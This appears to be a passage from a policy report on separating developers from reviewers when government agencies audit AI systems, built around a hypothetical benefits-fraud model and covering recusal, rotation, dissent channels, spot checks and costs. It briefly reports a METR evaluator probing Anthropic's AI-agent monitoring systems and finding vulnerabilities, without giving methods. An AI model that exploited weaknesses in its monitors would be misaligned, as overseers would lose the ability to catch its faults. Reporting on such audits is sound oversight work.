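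At the benefits agency, this could put the head of the claims office on the board that decides on the fraud model. RegLab bases its case for including such people on the Social Security Administration, where staff who knew the work found "easy wins" for machine learning. But spotting a good use for AI is a different job from deciding whether a particular model is safe. The head of the claims office could instead answer the board's questions and leave before it votes.

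Caputo proposes three layers of review. An audit unit inside each agency would check that agency's systems first. Because the unit may share the blind spots of the teams it checks, inspectors general and GAO would audit from outside. A central office, perhaps in OMB, would examine the systems with the highest stakes. Each AI system would have a "Model and System Dossier", a file on its data, tests, known failures, changes and monitoring. A model that recommends denying benefits would need a longer file than one that sorts mail. If an agency passed its audits, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw.

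Caputo expects critics to object that this adds procedure to a government already slowed by it. Caputo replies that an agency can reuse an audit method across many systems, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. If audit costs instead rise in step with complexity, Caputo says, the proposal fails. An agency could check by logging audit hours. If the first fraud model takes 400 hours to audit and the third, very similar one also takes 400, reusing the method has not saved time.

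Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, would not let agencies judge the AI they use. They write about police use of general-purpose AI, meaning language models that people can direct to almost any task with a written prompt. Police forces want the extra productivity, vendors want the sale, and governments have promised savings, so Relins and Birks call for an expert body independent of all three. It could approve a use, set conditions, demand a new evaluation when the model changes, and suspend its approval. They want police to pause operational use until there is enough evidence.

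A single body would make good use of scarce experts, but it might also be the only organisation able to judge its own evaluations. Relins and Birks, who acknowledge that no country has such a body yet, say it must publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. That works only if some outsiders have the skill to do so.

Relins and Birks are less worried about systems like the fraud model, because a narrow model with one measurable task can be tested with established methods. If the agency had a language model summarise claimants' letters and fed the summaries into the fraud score, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose AI, since any fault in the summaries would carry through to the score.

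Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) think much of the necessary law already exists, as they explain in *The Law of Evaluation*. (Ho also signed the RegLab letter.) The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals and measure results. The Evidence Act of 2018 makes them plan evaluations, and procurement law lets them test what they buy. Under the proposed scheme, every AI project would have performance measures, riskier ones would also have continuing quality checks, and the most consequential would go through a pilot or a randomised trial.

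These laws have had little effect on AI so far. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses in 2024 that could affect people's rights, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. Customs and Border Protection has a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo. In one budget document, the system exceeded its target on every measure. These were measures such as uptime and the number of shipments examined, and none covered false alarms.

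Ho and colleagues concede that evaluation under these laws can become "compliance theater". They reply that the laws provide a framework, and that the outcome depends on whether agencies measure specific errors, give evaluators independent access to data, and penalise vendors that refuse tests. This is fair, but evaluation also requires staff, and they report that the Treasury Department employs more than 100,000 people and has fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

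An agency could also send its reviewers to the developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for the leading AI companies. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. In March 2026, an employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

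A reviewer who sat with the benefits agency's data scientists for two weeks would probably hear about the homeless shelter over lunch. The developers would have no say in the findings, but they would lose some working time to questions, and the reviewer might grow fond of them.

### Dividing the work on the fraud model

The following division of work combines parts of these proposals with practices from NASA, the banks and Canada. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

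| Stage | What the developers do | What someone else does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List known faults and write tests likely to break the model | Testers from another team add tests of their own |
| Testing | Explain odd results | The testers run everything on data the developers never saw |
| Findings | Point out factual errors in the draft | A reviewer outside the developers' reporting line writes the report |
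| Decision | Estimate what each repair would take | The official who accepts the risk answers each finding in writing |
| Monitoring | Diagnose and repair faults | The reviewer closes each incident |

The developers go first because they know where the model is weak. For the fraud model, they would list the gaps in the labels, the deleted claims and the problem with the shelter. Then they would write tests designed to make the model fail, such as a batch of claims from student dormitories.

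Developers have a reason to write easy tests and leave awkward faults off their list, much as the German project teams trimmed their plans before a compliance review. The agency can reduce the temptation by treating a disclosed fault as a normal part of the job and a concealed one as a serious matter. The reviewer should also compare the list with the team's own record of bugs and changes.

Data scientists from another team then test the model on new claims. They need new claims even if the developers are honest, because picking the best of several versions on one set of data inflates the score. Suppose the developers try 20 versions on a test with 100 known frauds, and each version would catch 60 percent of frauds in the long run. Luck alone moves each score by about five points in either direction. If the versions miss different frauds, the best of the 20 will typically score about 69 percent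 on the test but only about 60 percent on new claims.

The testers should also confirm that the version they tested is the one that goes live, which they can do by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from the entire file. Comparing file sizes is not enough. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a check of public web addresses in which 298 pages had changed, but 294 of them were still the same length.

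The same work warns about auditors that share components with the systems they audit. If testers write test cases for a chatbot using an AI assistant that runs on the same language model, the two may fail on the same cases. The testers would do better to use an assistant that runs on a different model.

Testers from a neighbouring team may still miss the same flaws as the developers, as in the invented example of 100 flaws. This is one reason to have a reviewer from another part of the agency. The reviewer decides whether the tests were good enough, asks for more if they were not, and writes the findings. Developers can say that a number is wrong, but the reviewer decides what to change and records any remaining dispute.

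The published version should omit some details, such as the exact score that triggers an investigation, because revealing it would help fraudsters. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive information on narrow grounds. The evaluator would keep control of the text and tell readers whether the missing parts affect the conclusions.

Next, the official who accepts the risk replies to every finding. The reply can give a date for the repair, a reason for accepting the fault, or a reason for thinking the reviewer is wrong. OMB does not require this, but an agency can require it in its own policy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software used in DNA analysis, treats an audit as part of a larger process in which someone has to act on the results. It warns that a badly designed audit can lead to "audit washing", in which the audit gives a faulty system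 credibility.

Suppose the reviewer finds that the fraud model's true recall is close to 60 percent. The official might answer that 60 percent is still better than the old rules achieved, and that the agency will stop using the 90 percent figure in its savings estimates. That could be a good answer, and an inspector general could check it a year later.

After launch, the developers are usually the best people to find out what has gone wrong. Suppose flags in one state double in a week. A developer finds that a large payroll company changed its file format, and repairs the import. The developer may think the problem is solved, but some honest claimants are now under investigation because of the import error. The reviewer would check a sample of claims processed since the repair and confirm that the claims office had dropped the mistaken investigations before closing the incident.

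The claims office can also help with monitoring by reporting how often investigators reject the model's flags. Caputo suggests watching such figures, since an official who never overrules an AI system is probably not reviewing its output.

Anyone on the project should be able to pause the model briefly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar rule for an imagined government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. A junior engineer could stop training at once, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The benefits agency has much less at stake, and a pause would disrupt little because claims would go back to the old method for a day or two.

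The agency also has to decide which changes need a new review. Caputo would ask whether an update changes the outcomes, the factors that drive them, the treatment of different groups, or the basic design of the system. By that test, retraining that raised the share of claims flagged from 1.5 to 2.5 percent would need a new review, but repairing the payroll import would not.

### What the safeguards cost

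**Recusal**, or stepping aside from a vote on one's own system, causes almost no difficulty in a large department. On a small board, it may remove the only member who understands the model, so the others need to hear that person's evidence first. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest for AI auditors. A similar register of board members' projects would let colleagues see who should step aside.

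**Rotation with a waiting period** lets developers take turns as reviewers, but not of anything they worked on recently. An agency with 12 data scientists that always keeps two on review loses a sixth of its building capacity. If four of the 12 worked on the fraud model in the past year, only eight can review it. The waiting period should also apply to reviewers who are about to join a development team. A longer wait gives more protection but leaves reviewers with older knowledge of the agency's systems.

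**A separate reporting line** keeps the developers' manager from controlling the reviewer's workload and career. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest, then a second team in the same reporting line, then an outside organisation that the audited body pays. An auditor ranks highest if someone else appoints and pays them and they have an enforceable right of access. The benefits agency's reviewer would not reach the highest rank, but could report to the deputy head who chairs the AI governance board. The agency would have to fund the post, and the reviewer would hear less of the developers' everyday conversation.

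*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) could help an agency keep that post affordable. According to the paper, auditing a model itself is expensive, needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly, while auditing who may approve a launch, or how staff report problems, costs much less and stays valid longer. An agency could therefore check those procedures across all its systems and save detailed model tests for the ones with the highest stakes, although the procedural checks would not find the missing fraud labels.

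**Recorded dissent** gives staff a way to object that their manager can't ignore. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from those that have to resolve it, and points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. There, a three-person panel considers an employee's technical objection. Ideally, its members have the relevant expertise and are outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case.

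Such a panel might have helped the Boeing representatives whose questions about MCAS never reached the FAA. But each dispute would take three skilled people away from other work. The panel also can't remove the fear of retaliation. Retaliation has sometimes happened even though most agencies forbid it, and in a team of two data scientists, everyone would know who had objected.

**Protected time** stops a project team from rushing its reviewer. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), AI companies have reportedly limited what outside evaluators can see and given them extremely short deadlines. The benefits agency could guarantee its reviewer 30 working days, starting when the file is complete. If the developers expect the fraud model to save $50,000 a month, that six-week delay costs about $70,000 in lost savings,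 although the reviewer still has to check the developers' estimate.

**Outside spot checks** test whether the internal process works. If an agency has ten systems and an outsider tests two of them at random each year, each system has a 67 percent chance of being tested at least once in five years. The program that runs the system should not choose or pay the tester. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India as evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully. Brundage and colleagues would also restrict auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

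*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit that closely resembles a check on the fraud model. It covers a system at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, and uses a tool that searches for groups the system treats differently, so the auditor doesn't have to name them beforehand. Many audit reports stay private, but this one is public, so other agencies can copy its method.

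The expense of a spot check includes the legal work needed to let an outsider see claimants' records. If the agency bought the model, the contract must also allow the test. Ho and colleagues describe an elite law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. OMB's contract rules protect federal agencies better, but they don't make clear whether an agency may share a vendor's test results with an outside evaluator it has hired. Ho and colleagues want OMB to state that it may.

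### A version for a small agency

Suppose a small agency has two data scientists, and both built its fraud model. It has no other team to run the tests and nobody to rotate in, but it can still separate the technical check from the formal review.

One developer spends three days answering a standard set of questions about labels, deleted data, thresholds and past failures. A data scientist borrowed from another agency spends a week testing the model on a few hundred new claims. An employee who did not help develop the model, such as the head of quality control for claims, then spends a week reading the results and writing the findings. This employee meets OMB's requirement that the reviewer work within the agency. The official who accepts the risk takes two days to reply.

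Gomez and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI companies, where an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. This suits a small agency because the employee knows the claims and will still be there next year, while the borrowed expert knows how models fail. However, the employee may accept whatever the expert writes, so the expert should explain each finding in plain terms and say what evidence would change it. The employee also needs enough seniority to insist that problems are fixed, as in the banks' idea of effective challenge.

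To borrow an expert, two small agencies could trade reviewers, but each would then have a reason to go easy on the other, which is why Canada's guide advises caution about such arrangements. A ring of three agencies, each reviewing the next, would be a little better. An agency could also bring in a university researcher on a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

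A shared office would be more dependable than any of these. GSA used to have one, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which filled key positions with temporary experts. From 2015, it completed more than 120 evaluations across the government. Ho and colleagues consider it a good template for evaluating AI, but report that it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. A replacement with only a few staff could serve many small agencies. If each technical check took a week, one full-time tester could do around 40 a year.

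### When the full version costs too much

A rough calculation shows how much depends on scale. Suppose the full version takes 15 weeks of staff time: two for the developers, six for the testers, six for the reviewer and one for the official and the board. The small-agency version takes three weeks. At $4,000 a week, the full version costs $60,000 and the small-agency version $12,000. Suppose also that each wrongful flag costs an honest claimant $500 in lost time and late bills.

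The small agency's model wrongly flags 30 people a year, or 150 over five years of use. A large agency's model wrongly flags 3,000 a year, or 15,000 over the same period.

| | Full version | Small-agency version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Wrongful flags it must prevent to cover that cost | 120 | 24 |
| Share of the small agency's wrongful flags | 80% | 16% |
| Share of the large agency's wrongful flags | 0.8% | 0.16% |

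The small agency would have to prevent four in five mistakes to get its money back from the full version, which is unlikely because hardly any review prevents that many. The large agency would have to prevent fewer than one in a hundred. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of delay and later monitoring, as well as the frauds that a better model would catch. They also measure every harm in money. If the small agency's model might discriminate unlawfully, or if a mistake could leave someone without food or medicine, the full version may be worth paying for anyway.

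Many tools don't need a separate reviewer or a dissent panel. RegLab warned OMB in 2023 that heavy procedures written for risky AI could also cover campsite permits and software that reads handwritten digits, which the Postal Service began using in 1965. A digit reader needs only an accuracy test and someone to correct its mistakes. Delaying such tools also harms people. In 2023 the IRS still had people typing in numbers from paper tax returns, and RegLab blamed this for a backlog of 10.2 million returns.
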